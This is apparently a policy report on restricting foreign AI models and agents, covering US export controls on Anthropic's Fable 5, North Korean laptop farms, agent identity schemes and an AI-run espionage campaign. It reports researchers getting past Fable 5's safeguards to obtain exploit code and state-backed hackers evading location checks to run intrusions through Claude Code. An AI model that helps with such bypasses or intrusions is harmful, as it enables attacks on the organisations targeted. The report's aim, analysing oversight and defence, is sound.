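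Disclosure would help most with K3 and other models hidden inside products. A bank could learn that its software supplier relied on one and ask how the supplier had tested it. The rule would need to define how much retraining it takes before a model no longer counts as Chinese. Thomson Reuters, for example, uses a version of Alibaba's Qwen that it has "substantially retrained". Disclosure would add little for Kimi Claw, because its users already know they are using Moonshot's service and their employers may not know that anyone is using it. Remler considers labels meaningless without published test results, since customers couldn't tell a risky use from a harmless one.

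Congress has already tried informal pressure. On 29 April 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, announced an investigation of Airbnb and Anysphere. The House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026) accused the two companies of threatening critical infrastructure by building on "Chinese Communist AI models". The chairs' language was milder by July, when they also wrote to DoorDash, the food delivery company. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026) quotes them as recognising that Chinese models offer lower costs and more customisation, and as favouring tailored safeguards for sensitive uses.

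Airbnb told the committees that it runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash said it had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It estimated that replacing one of them, which was part of a larger system, could take six months. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer, so spending figures would not have revealed their use of these models.

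Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) found no accusation of lawbreaking in the parts of the committees' report that it reviewed. The pressure doesn't seem to have ended the companies' use of Chinese models. Airbnb told Reuters in November that it relied "overwhelmingly" on American models, but it defended its use of a few Chinese ones through approved American providers. Letters from Congress may make a well-known brand more careful, but they are unlikely to reach a small start-up or an individual with a Kimi Claw account.

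### Safety tests as a condition of market access

*Regulate, Don’t Ban* proposes the same rule for every developer. A model could enter the American market only after passing tests for cybersecurity, biological weapons and loss of human control, and regulators could withdraw it later if further testing found a flaw. China already assesses both foreign and domestic models, so it would have little basis for objecting.

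This would be fairer than a ban on named companies, and it would give Moonshot a reason to improve its safeguards. A regulator could test Kimi Claw and order it off the market if a later version failed. But passing the tests would not resolve IAPS's main objection, because no test of a model can show what Chinese authorities might require Moonshot to do with users' data. Rules on data and ownership would also be needed.

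The tests would have to come before K3's weights are published. Moonshot left only 11 days between launch and publication, and an American regulator has no power to delay a release in Beijing. If K3 failed afterwards, the regulator could order American hosts to drop it, but could not withdraw the copies people already had. Anthropic acknowledges that testing would need to be global and include China to be effective. It thinks global testing may be possible for biological weapons risks, which China also has reason to fear.

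Testers would also have to decide whether to test open-weight models with their safeguards on or off. Testing with them off is the cautious choice, because users can remove them. But a capable American open-weight model could then fail too, while an equally capable closed model passed. Applying the same test to every model might therefore restrict open weights in general, which the companies behind the letter oppose.

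### What Washington had adopted by December 2026

By early December the United States had not restricted private use of Kimi Claw, K3 or any other Chinese model. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that, as of October, the Commerce Department had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation. Reuters reported on 20 November that officials had not taken punitive action against Chinese AI companies. A disclosure requirement was still only an idea, and neither an ICTS order nor mandatory testing was in force. The federal order against DeepSeek covers government systems and does not name Moonshot.

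The House committees published their report that same day. Their first two recommendations are to build an American alternative and to find out which models are running. American open-weight models exist, including Nvidia's Nemotron and Meta's Muse Glimmer, but the committees found that none matched the Chinese models' combination of price and performance. The three most used models on the marketplace OpenRouter in October were all Chinese. Reuters reported in September that a federal website used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

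The only major new restriction was on chips. Since 19 November, data centres that use advanced American chips have needed a licence to supply significant computing power to companies based in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule may slow the development of Moonshot's next model, but it does not restrict copies of K3. Uren considers chip controls the most effective way for the United States to stay ahead, and they avoid direct conflict with the American companies that use Chinese models.

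Beijing could also cut off those companies' access. Lawfare's *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* reports that the Chinese government was considering export restrictions on AI technology, including open-weight models. Under such restrictions, Americans would keep the weights they had already downloaded but might not be able to get the next version.

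## When the agent's home government cuts off access: the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 order

A government can make a foreign hosted model harder to reach, but the provider's home government can have it switched off for everyone. The United States did this in June 2026, apparently without intending to cut off every user. An accountant in Madrid whose agent ran on Anthropic's Fable 5 lost the model overnight, though no Spanish authority had asked for any restriction.

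### The order of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against hacking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

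At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence for any export or transfer of the two models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (News Times, 2026). A foreign person is, broadly, anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or a company incorporated outside the United States. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane.

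The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Rozenshtein (2026) warned in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that a control on foreign staff could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Officials may have been worried about theft as well as the safeguards. A Bloomberg report in Insurance Journal describes growing concern in Washington that adversaries could steal model weights, perhaps with an insider's help.

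Anthropic could not separate its foreign users from the rest, so it disabled both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) called the order a misunderstanding. The company's other models kept working, so the accountant in Madrid could have switched the agent to an older one, such as Opus 4.8.

The two sides disagreed about how serious the bypass was. Anthropic said that weaker models could find the same flaws. In its later tests, Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 also reproduced the exploit code. An administration official told Axios that the government had first tried to get Anthropic to pause the release. Another official, quoted by IAPP, called export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". About 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions.

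Anthropic ran the tests itself, but if the results are right, the order did little to keep this ability from foreigners. The government has published less of its evidence than Anthropic has. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee in July that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler also confirmed that other agencies had not formally reviewed it.

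### Is using a model an export?

The order was an "is-informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. These letters take effect immediately, without public consultation. BIS had previously used them to block sales of advanced chips to China.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two legal grounds in the letter. The first is a power under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The second ground is an odd basis for a rule that also covered civilians from countries such as Canada and Spain.

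It is also doubtful that using a hosted model counts as an export. The weights stay on the provider's servers, and the user receives only the replies. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if it transfers no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought Commerce lacked this power.

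The rule on foreigners inside the United States has a similar problem. It applies when someone "releases" technology or source code to them, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it a stretch to treat a model's answers as a release of the model. Commerce could reply that users can copy much of a model's ability through distillation. But giving a foreigner in the United States a compiled program doesn't count as an export under the rules, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

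Rozenshtein finds the government's position more plausible. A reply that helps someone build a cyberweapon might itself be controlled technology. That would justify blocking such replies, but it would justify blocking all foreign access only if Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop them.

Legion, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside. Anthropic negotiated instead, and Commerce withdrew the order a week after Legion sued. The courts may therefore not decide whether the government can lawfully use this power until it does so again.

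### How access returned

Mythos 5 came back first, on 26 June, when Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide it to a list of approved organisations. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter, which also exempted those organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Fable 5 remained under the licence requirement.

Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic made Fable 5 available worldwide again on 1 July. Access to Mythos 5 stayed limited to selected partners, as it had been before the order.

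Lutnick's letter of 30 June records three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on standards for releasing models, and to report malicious activity. Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique Amazon had found. Anthropic says the classifier succeeds in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. The company also promised to expand the government's early access to important new models and their safeguards.

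Commerce kept the right to bring back the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Spencer Fane notes that the letter sets no criteria for doing so and guarantees no notice, hearing or appeal. Ten days before the order, President Trump had created a voluntary scheme for the government to examine powerful models before release. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the scheme. A provider that has been through this, or seen it happen to a competitor, will probably take an informal request from Washington seriously.

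### Why nationality is harder to check than location

Anthropic already uses signs of location, such as network addresses and billing details, to refuse customers in China, though some evade these checks by using relays. If the Commerce Department had told Anthropic to cut off users in one more country, it could probably have done so within hours, with similar evasion.

None of these signs reveals a person's citizenship. A German engineer in Boston can have an American address, phone and credit card, and an American on holiday in Berlin connects from Germany. Anthropic said it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

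To apply the order, Anthropic would have needed documents from every user. The ID check it introduced for some users in April would not have been enough. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the check, run by a contractor called Persona, accepts driver's licences. Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s New ID Checks for Claude Won’t Save Fable 5* points out that in most US states these don't show citizenship. Foreigners on visas can also get them.

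Citizens who have an American passport could use it to prove their citizenship. Permanent residents, whom the order did not count as foreign, would also have to show proof of their residency status, because their passports come from other countries. Anthropic would hold, directly or through a contractor, a record of the citizenship or immigration status of a very large number of people. It would also need some assurance that each account was still being used by the person it had checked.

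Business accounts are even harder to screen. According to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, the verification terms that took effect in July cover only consumer plans. A company may use a single account to build Claude into software for thousands of employees. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns customers that a foreign employee might use a restricted model indirectly, through a coding tool or an autonomous agent. The provider can't see this, so the employer would have to check its staff and block some of them from using the tool. If an American firm's agent answers an email from a colleague in Toronto, it isn't obvious whether the colleague has used the model.

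Anthropic's updated privacy policy allows it to collect data on citizenship and nationality, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), which presumed that the update was a response to the order. That is unlikely, because Gizmodo dates the update to 8 June, four days before Lutnick's letter. An Anthropic engineer also said the verification update had nothing to do with the two models.

Even a perfect nationality check might not have made anyone much safer. An essay on Verfassungsblog (2026), a site on constitutional law, argues that an American can misuse a tool for finding software flaws as easily as a foreigner can. Nationality may matter more to the risk that a foreign spy inside the company steals the model's weights, but that risk doesn't depend on whether ordinary customers can send prompts.

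### China's draft export rules

China has also been considering limits on foreign access to its best models. In July 2026 Reuters reported that the commerce ministry had spent a month discussing the idea with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. The Next Web's *China weighs curbing overseas access to its top AI models* says the talks covered closed and open-weight models, including some not yet released. The report relied on three unnamed people, and Quartz (2026) notes that there was no timetable and no certainty that any limits would follow.

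On 16 October China's commerce and science ministries published a draft revision of the country's list of technologies whose export is banned or restricted. The draft would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), from the state newspaper Global Times, describes two of the proposed bans. One covers the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data. The other covers the core technology of AI agents that serve critical information infrastructure, national defence or core government work. Other technologies on the list could still be exported under conditions. The commerce ministry called the revision routine and said it was not aimed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026).

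The Chinese draft differs from the American order in how it treats remote access to models, the issue that troubled the lawyers. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment abroad of models containing restricted technology but excludes access through an API, the interface that lets a program send requests to a hosted model. EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) also distinguishes transferring technology from providing access. A Chinese company could therefore keep selling foreigners access to a model even if it had to keep the model itself in China.

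This would help other governments that want to block Chinese agents. If Moonshot could offer its next model to foreigners only from servers in China, a supplier in Ohio that can run Kimi K3 independently could not do the same with the new model. The supplier's agent would have to contact Moonshot for every command, so American authorities could use network blocks or an order like the one against Kaspersky to stop it.

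The same change would strengthen the case for blocking, because European regulators' objections to DeepSeek's app would then apply to the supplier's data too.

How much this would help depends on which models the final rules restrict and how readily Beijing grants permission. The bans that Global Times describes cover sensitive systems that Chinese companies might never have published. The rules might not cover an ordinary open-weight model for writing code.

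### Asking the provider or its government

The Spanish government has no equivalent of Lutnick's letter. If it wanted to stop an American-hosted agent from operating in Spain, it could make the trade costly at home or ask for help from someone who controls the servers.

A foreign government that asked Washington to cut off an agent would probably succeed only if Washington already wanted to do so. In June it acted on its own view of a security risk, and the abrupt withdrawal also weakened allies' cyber defences, according to Axios. When access returned, Lutnick wrote that officials had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026). The administration also has a strategy of spreading American AI abroad, so it has little reason to close a foreign market as a favour. Beijing promised after the DeepSeek order to protect its companies' rights, so it would have even less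 reason to withdraw Kimi Claw at Washington's request.

Two governments might agree more easily about a danger they share, such as a model that helps criminals attack both countries. Even then, the home government has to consider its own users. The June order took Fable 5 away from Americans too, which gave Washington a reason to settle quickly.

A provider may be more willing to withdraw from a country if it loses little by doing so, as DeepSeek was in Italy and South Korea. Refusing service by location is fairly easy, and a company will give up a small market more readily than a large one. It may also want to protect its other business in the country. But it can return if its interests change, and the state that asked it to leave would again have only its domestic powers to rely on.

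### The case for domestic systems

Many foreign officials and companies saw the order as a reason to depend less on the United States. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's executive vice-president for technology sovereignty, called it "another wake-up call". *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models* (Kerry, 2026) quotes her and counts some 135 publicly funded projects for national AI systems in 46 countries. In India, *The AI Kill Switch, And Why Sovereign AI Just Became Non-Negotiable* (Kohli, 2026) also argued for less dependence on the United States two days after the order. Lawfare reports that the Japanese company Sakana advertised a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

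Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, argues against interpreting the order as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe or another ally. This seems right about the motive, since Americans lost the models too. But a firm in Madrid loses its agent whatever the motive, and Commerce has said it may impose the requirement again.

A national model is an expensive way to deal with that risk. Kerry, a former acting US commerce secretary, cites research concluding that no country, including the United States or China, can develop AI entirely alone. A European model that runs on American chips still depends on American export policy, and it may be less capable than the model it replaces. Spencer Fane suggests a more modest step, which is for companies to have a substitute ready and settle in the contract what happens if a government withdraws the model. This would have been enough for many firms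 in June, because other Claude models and competitors' models stayed online.

Governments have another reason to pay for a good domestic system, because it makes banning foreign agents less disruptive. China could warn its programmers about Claude Code partly because they had Chinese models to use instead.

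## Foreign operators behind domestic machines: rented servers, laptop farms and agent identification

A block at the border can stop a foreign agent only if its activity visibly comes from abroad. An operator in another country can avoid the block by renting a server in the target country or controlling a laptop there remotely. The agent's traffic then reaches websites and company networks from a domestic address. The operator's connection to the machine still crosses the border, but it is encrypted and looks much like that of an employee on a business trip.

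North Korea has used laptop farms for years to place human workers in American companies. An AI agent could work through the same machines.

### Laptops in American homes

North Korea has trained thousands of IT workers to take remote jobs under other people's identities and hand over their pay, which helps fund its weapons programmes. Many of them live in China or Russia. When an American company hires one, it posts a work laptop to what it believes is the new employee's home. The address belongs to a paid helper, who connects the laptop to the internet and lets the worker operate it from abroad. Investigators call a home full of such laptops a laptop farm.

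Christina Chapman ran a laptop farm in Arizona. The IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025) reports that investigators seized more than 90 laptops from her home in October 2023. Notes showed the company and identity associated with each laptop. She had also sent 49 laptops and other devices abroad, some to a Chinese city on the North Korean border.

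In June 2025 the Justice Department announced searches of 29 known or suspected laptop farms in 16 states and the seizure of about 200 computers. The totals appear to include eight searches from October 2024, which were part of a case against Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang of New Jersey. Kejia Wang managed at least five helpers who together kept hundreds of company computers in their homes, according to the department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*. In November 2025 the department announced five more guilty pleas, including one from a man who was a soldier at the time of the scheme and earned at least $51,397 from it.

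| Case | American companies affected | Revenue from the scheme | Prison sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christina Chapman | 309 | More than $17 million | 102 months (July 2025) |
| Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang | More than 100 | More than $5 million | 108 and 92 months (April 2026) |
| Five guilty pleas of November 2025 | More than 136 | More than $2.2 million | Still to come at the time of the announcement |

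Together these schemes brought in about $24 million over several years. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, cites an estimate that all North Korean schemes of this kind bring in $800 million a year. Even if much of that money comes from other countries, prosecutors have probably reached only a small part of the activity.

The workers also had access to their employers' files. In the Wang case, someone abroad used a company laptop to open technical data from a Californian defence contractor, some of it subject to military export controls. A firewall that blocked foreign addresses would probably have allowed the connection, because it came from the company's own laptop in the United States.

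### What AI added

Anthropic (2025) found that North Korean operatives had used Claude to invent professional backgrounds, pass coding tests and do their jobs at large American technology companies. Some of them could not write basic code or communicate professionally in English without it. The regime previously had to train each worker for years, which limited how many it could send. Skadden's *North Korean Remote IT Worker Fraud* (2026), a law firm's guide for employers, adds that AI coding tools let one operative hold several jobs at once by producing mediocre code for each.

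Such an operative does little more than pass the employer's tasks to a model and send back the model's code. An agent could take over most of that role. The person in charge is almost the only foreign part of this arrangement, since the laptop belongs to an American company, sits in an American home and may be running code from an American model. A ban on foreign models or foreign servers would not affect it.

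Anthropic closed the accounts it found and shared its findings with the authorities. This probably slowed the operatives down, but they could try to open new accounts or switch to an open-weight model.

### How employers found them

The Justice Department's announcements don't explain what first led investigators to the farms. Two companies have described how they caught someone themselves.

Amazon sent a laptop to Arizona for an administrator hired through a staffing agency. Security software on the laptop raised an alarm because keystrokes took 110 milliseconds to reach Amazon's servers instead of the usual few dozen, according to heise online's *Fractions of a second betray North Koreans*. The delay suggested that the person typing was far away. *Amazon Detects North Korean IT Infiltrator via Latency Clues* (Underhill, 2025) quotes Amazon's security chief, Stephen Schmidt, as saying the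 company would not have found the worker if it hadn't been looking for North Koreans.

The other company was Nisos, which investigates this kind of fraud and received an application from one of the workers in June 2025. *North Korean Hiring Fraud Runs on AI and US Laptop Farms* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the résumé repeated the job advertisement almost word for word and listed tools that hadn't existed when the applicant claimed to have used them. In interviews, the applicant seemed to be reading out answers from an AI tool. When the interviewers asked about a Florida hurricane they had made up, the applicant reported a little rain and wind. Nisos then posted a monitored laptop to the address it had received. The laptop's camera showed a closet stacked with machines, and Nisos found about 40 devices on the network, roughly half of them in use.

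Both companies made their discoveries by comparing a person's story with small details of how that person behaved, not by watching traffic at the border. Such comparisons take time and a reason to be suspicious. An agent might not give itself away in the same manner. For example, one that ran on the laptop itself would not show a typing delay. But an agent that worked day and night would stay logged in unusually long and record implausibly many hours. The FBI's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), a joint warning with allied countries, tells online job platforms to look for accounts with either sign.

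### Arresting the hosts

When foreign operators use domestic laptops, the state can arrest people and seize machines on its own territory. Chapman and the Wangs went to prison, but the eight others charged with Zhenxing Wang, all Chinese or Taiwanese nationals, were still at large in April 2026.

Raids on laptop farms continued in September 2026, when federal agents searched more than 40 homes in Texas and seized 187 laptops and other devices (Greig, 2026, *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms*). Researchers expect the disruption to be short-lived, according to iTnews' *US raids 40 laptop farms for North Korean IT workers*.

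New hosts are fairly easy to recruit. According to an FBI advisory cited by Greig, North Koreans look for Americans under financial stress and pose as, for example, Eastern Europeans displaced by the war in Ukraine. They now pay Americans to appear on camera, attend meetings or give fingerprints, and they pass some of the work to freelancers in countries such as Pakistan and Nigeria. Long prison sentences may deter people who know what they are helping with, but perhaps not those who think they are helping a refugee.

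### Customer checks for rented servers

Renting a server is simpler than recruiting a host, since it usually takes only an account and a means of payment. The United States has considered a know-your-customer rule, which would require cloud companies to verify their customers' identities. On 19 January 2021, the day before his first term ended, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on foreign hackers' use of American cloud services, which required the Commerce Department to propose such a rule.

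Commerce asked for ideas in September 2021 and published a full proposal in January 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). It relied on IEEPA, the emergency powers law behind the ICTS authority. The proposal had three main parts:

- American providers of rented computing, and foreign companies that resell it, would have to verify the identity of foreign customers.
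- Providers would have to report any foreign customer who used their servers to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. FedScoop notes that the report would include the customer's name, address, phone number and IP address.
- Commerce could block certain customers or set conditions on their use of cloud services, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini explains.

The industry objected. The i2Coalition wrote *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) on behalf of hosting and cloud companies, most of them small or medium-sized. Identity checks cost such firms more per customer than they cost Amazon or Microsoft. In *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, Slack, Duffy and colleagues call the duties potentially burdensome and the definition of the services covered "expansive". The definition included proxy services, which pass on other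 people's traffic, and services that look up domain names. Providers would also have to check Americans to some extent, because they can't tell which customers are foreign without asking everybody.

The Department of Commerce does not appear to have finalized its proposed know-your-customer rule for AI cloud services. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA AI policy database based on a March 2025 copy, lists the rule as proposed and not enacted.

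Slack and colleagues compare the proposal to the rules that require financial companies to identify their customers. Those rules did not stop North Korean workers from receiving their wages through American accounts opened under stolen identities, or the Wangs from setting up shell companies with their own accounts. Under the 2024 proposal, an operator using a stolen American identity would have looked like a domestic customer, so the checks on foreign customers might never have applied.

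The reporting duty would also have missed most agents because it covered training a large model. Someone who rents a server to run an agent may only need a harness and a connection to a model hosted elsewhere.

Even so, a know-your-customer rule could be useful because it would stop careless operators and leave a record for the police to follow after an attack. A false identity takes effort to obtain, and each new server rented under it would risk exposing it. But operators could also rent from a provider the rule doesn't cover. And as with China's relay services, the person who passes the check may not be the one who uses the account.

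### The November 2026 rule on advanced chips

The chip rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 also concerns rented computers, but its aim is different. China can't freely buy the most advanced American AI chips, so Chinese companies have rented them in data centres in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule should stop companies from getting round the chip restrictions this way.

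According to Morrison Foerster, a company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer the chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that supplies "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The same applies if the customer's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, Commerce's measure of computing power, or roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator can't avoid the limit by spreading a customer's work across several buildings.

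A later change of use can also require a licence. Data centres that were already supplying such customers above the threshold have until mid-February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain one.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires data centres, foreign chip factories and chip exporters to investigate their customers, including any indirect Chinese ownership. Overseas data centres that serve companies in countries such as China, Russia, Iran and Cuba must identify their end users, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now requires a licence, with an exception for American-owned companies that meet reporting conditions. Systems that recommend products or videos do not count towards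 the data centre restrictions.

This is a kind of know-your-customer duty, meant to make it harder for Chinese companies to train advanced models on American chips abroad. It doesn't screen agents that act on American machines. An agent that logs in to an American company's payroll system needs far less computing power than the threshold, and if it uses a hosted model, its operator may need no advanced chips. Even if the rule slows Chinese developers down, it doesn't help American companies recognise their agents.

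The remote access bill that the House passed in January would give Commerce a firmer legal basis for licensing the rental of controlled chips, perhaps including those in American data centres. Its sponsor, Michael Lawler, a Republican congressman from New York, argued that existing controls let China use American technology through the cloud. A November ABC News report mentioned no Senate vote on the bill. Ordinary rented servers don't contain controlled chips, so a foreign operator could still run an agent on one.

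### China's identity system for agents

Customer checks identify the person who rents a machine. China is also building a way to identify the agent. On 26 June 2026, its market regulator released a seven-part national standard on how AI agents connect to one another. The standard is meant to create a single identity management framework for all agents, including rules for creating their identity codes, according to a state television report cited in *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026).

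He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, describe a state system that links each agent to a legally responsible person without telling the services it uses who that person is. Suppose the accountant from the invoice example worked in Shanghai and registered an agent:

1. The accountant proves their identity once, through an online service run by the Ministry of Public Security.
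2. The State Information Center, a separate government body, records which agent belongs to a coded reference for the accountant. It doesn't receive the accountant's name.
3. The agent holds a private key, a secret number that it uses to sign its actions. A bookkeeping service can check the signature and confirm that a verified person stands behind the agent.
4. If the agent commits fraud, investigators have to obtain the reference from the State Information Center and the matching name from the ministry. Neither body can identify the accountant alone.

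He and his colleagues argue that this kind of tracing matters because watching an anonymous agent, however closely, does not give a victim anyone to sue. The system was due to launch publicly in the third quarter of 2026, and the paper reports no results from its use. Two of the four authors work for bodies that help run it, but they are frank about its weaknesses. Law and administration keep the two agencies separate, with no mathematical barrier between them, so a government that can compel both can identify anybody. Whether this separation protects the accountant depends on how far Chinese courts and officials restrain such requests.

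Tracing an agent may also lead to the wrong person. Someone the paper calls a "straw principal" could lend their identity to an agent that another person controls. Laptop farms relied on the same trick. Americans lent their names to workers abroad and even took drug tests for them.

### Signed web requests

Other systems identify the company behind an agent instead of a person. HTTP Message Signatures, a standard that the Internet Engineering Task Force published in 2024, lets a program sign the requests it sends to a website. A working group called Web Bot Auth has been adapting the method for bots and AI agents.

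The agent's operator creates a pair of cryptographic keys, publishes one on its website and keeps the other secret. The agent signs parts of each request with the secret key and includes the public key's location. The website receiving the request fetches the public key and uses it to check the signature. OpenAI adopted the method for its ChatGPT agent in 2025, so a shop can distinguish that agent's requests from those that only copy its name.

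Checking signatures is more reliable than checking IP addresses, because cloud customers share addresses and operators change them. A valid signature shows that the sender holds the secret key for a particular website and that nobody altered the signed parts on the way. The shop can then admit agents from companies it trusts, limit how often they visit and complain to the operator if one misbehaves.

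A signature doesn't show whether the agent is safe or who gave it the task. If an agent is hijacked, its harmful requests are signed just like its legitimate ones. A signature also doesn't establish whether the agent is foreign, which can mean many things. A Chinese company could register an American website and publish a key there. An American firm's signed agent might also be working for a customer in Pyongyang.

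### Unregistered agents and the cost of checking everyone

Both systems identify only agents whose operators want to identify themselves. An operator who wants to hide can omit the signature and have the agent use an ordinary web browser. Human visitors don't sign their requests either, so a website can infer little from a missing signature. If the browser runs on a laptop in an American home, its IP address also looks domestic.

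An organisation can solve part of this problem on its own network. A bank can refuse every agent it has not registered, and companies that sell login software already offer to tie each agent to a named employee or department. This helps against agents that staff bring in themselves, but less against a fake employee, who has a real account and can let an agent use it.

On the open web, a site could exclude disguised agents only by making all visitors prove that they are people, or at least that a known person is responsible for them. Most visitors would lose a lot of privacy over a problem they have nothing to do with. People read about illnesses, look for new jobs and criticise their governments online partly because they don't have to give their names. Hiding the name from the website, as the Chinese system does, reduces the loss of privacy but doesn't remove it. A service can still link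 all of an agent's signed requests over time through its identifier, as He and colleagues acknowledge. More frequent signatures make harmful actions easier to trace but also give the service a fuller record of harmless ones.

The European Union's planned digital identity wallet would instead let users hold their own credentials and choose which details to reveal. A website could check that a user is an adult without learning their name. However, it could still turn away anyone who refused to share the details it requested.

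Foreign visitors would have particular difficulty, because national identity systems work best for people who have that country's documents, and a tourist or an overseas customer may have none that the system accepts. A North Korean operator with a borrowed local identity would not have this problem. He and colleagues predict that agent identity systems will split along legal borders, because countries with weak safeguards and countries with strong ones need different designs. A hotel in Shanghai might then be unable to verify an AI agent booking a room for an ordinary guest from Madrid. It would have to refuse the booking or give up the protection of verification.

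## Agents that enter without permission: hacking, criminal law and removal by court order

A website can turn away an agent that fails an identity check, but a hacker's agent bypasses the check by using a software flaw or a stolen password. The hacker has no app store listing or local customers that a government could threaten to cut off, and the computer's owner often doesn't know the agent is there.

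### The campaign of September 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic discovered that someone was using Claude Code to break into other organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations in several countries, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

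Anthropic estimates that AI carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as starting an attack or taking data out. In one example, the agent worked for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. Anthropic based the estimate partly on the speed of the requests, which at times reached several per second. The estimate covers effort but not the skill of the people who built the system directing the agents.

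The agent also made mistakes, such as reporting passwords that did not work and presenting public information as important discoveries. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Anthropic detected the campaign from activity on its own service. Over the next ten days it closed the accounts it found, notified affected organisations and shared information with the authorities.

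Some security researchers were sceptical. Anthropic had named no victims and published no technical traces, such as network addresses, that other defenders could have used to look for the same group. Outsiders therefore couldn't check the link to the Chinese state or the 80% to 90% figure. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, told Ars Technica that it was hard to believe attackers could get so much more out of the models than everyone else. Anthropic also had a commercial interest, since it sells AI to security teams and it urged them in the report to use more of it.

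If Anthropic's account is right, the operators and the system they built to direct the agents were foreign, but Claude Code and the model behind it were American. Neither a ban on Chinese models nor a sales ban like the one against Kaspersky would therefore have stopped the campaign. Anthropic already refused to serve anyone in China, but the group got accounts anyway.

### What had changed a year later

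Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, seems to weaken the doubts about autonomy. In most of the hacking operations it describes, AI carried out or coordinated the work, though people still set the targets and reviewed the stolen material. Anthropic had previously seen this way of working in one state-backed group, but it had since spread to every type of attacker the company investigated, including individuals working alone. Anthropic picked these cases because they were notable, so they don't show how common such attacks are.

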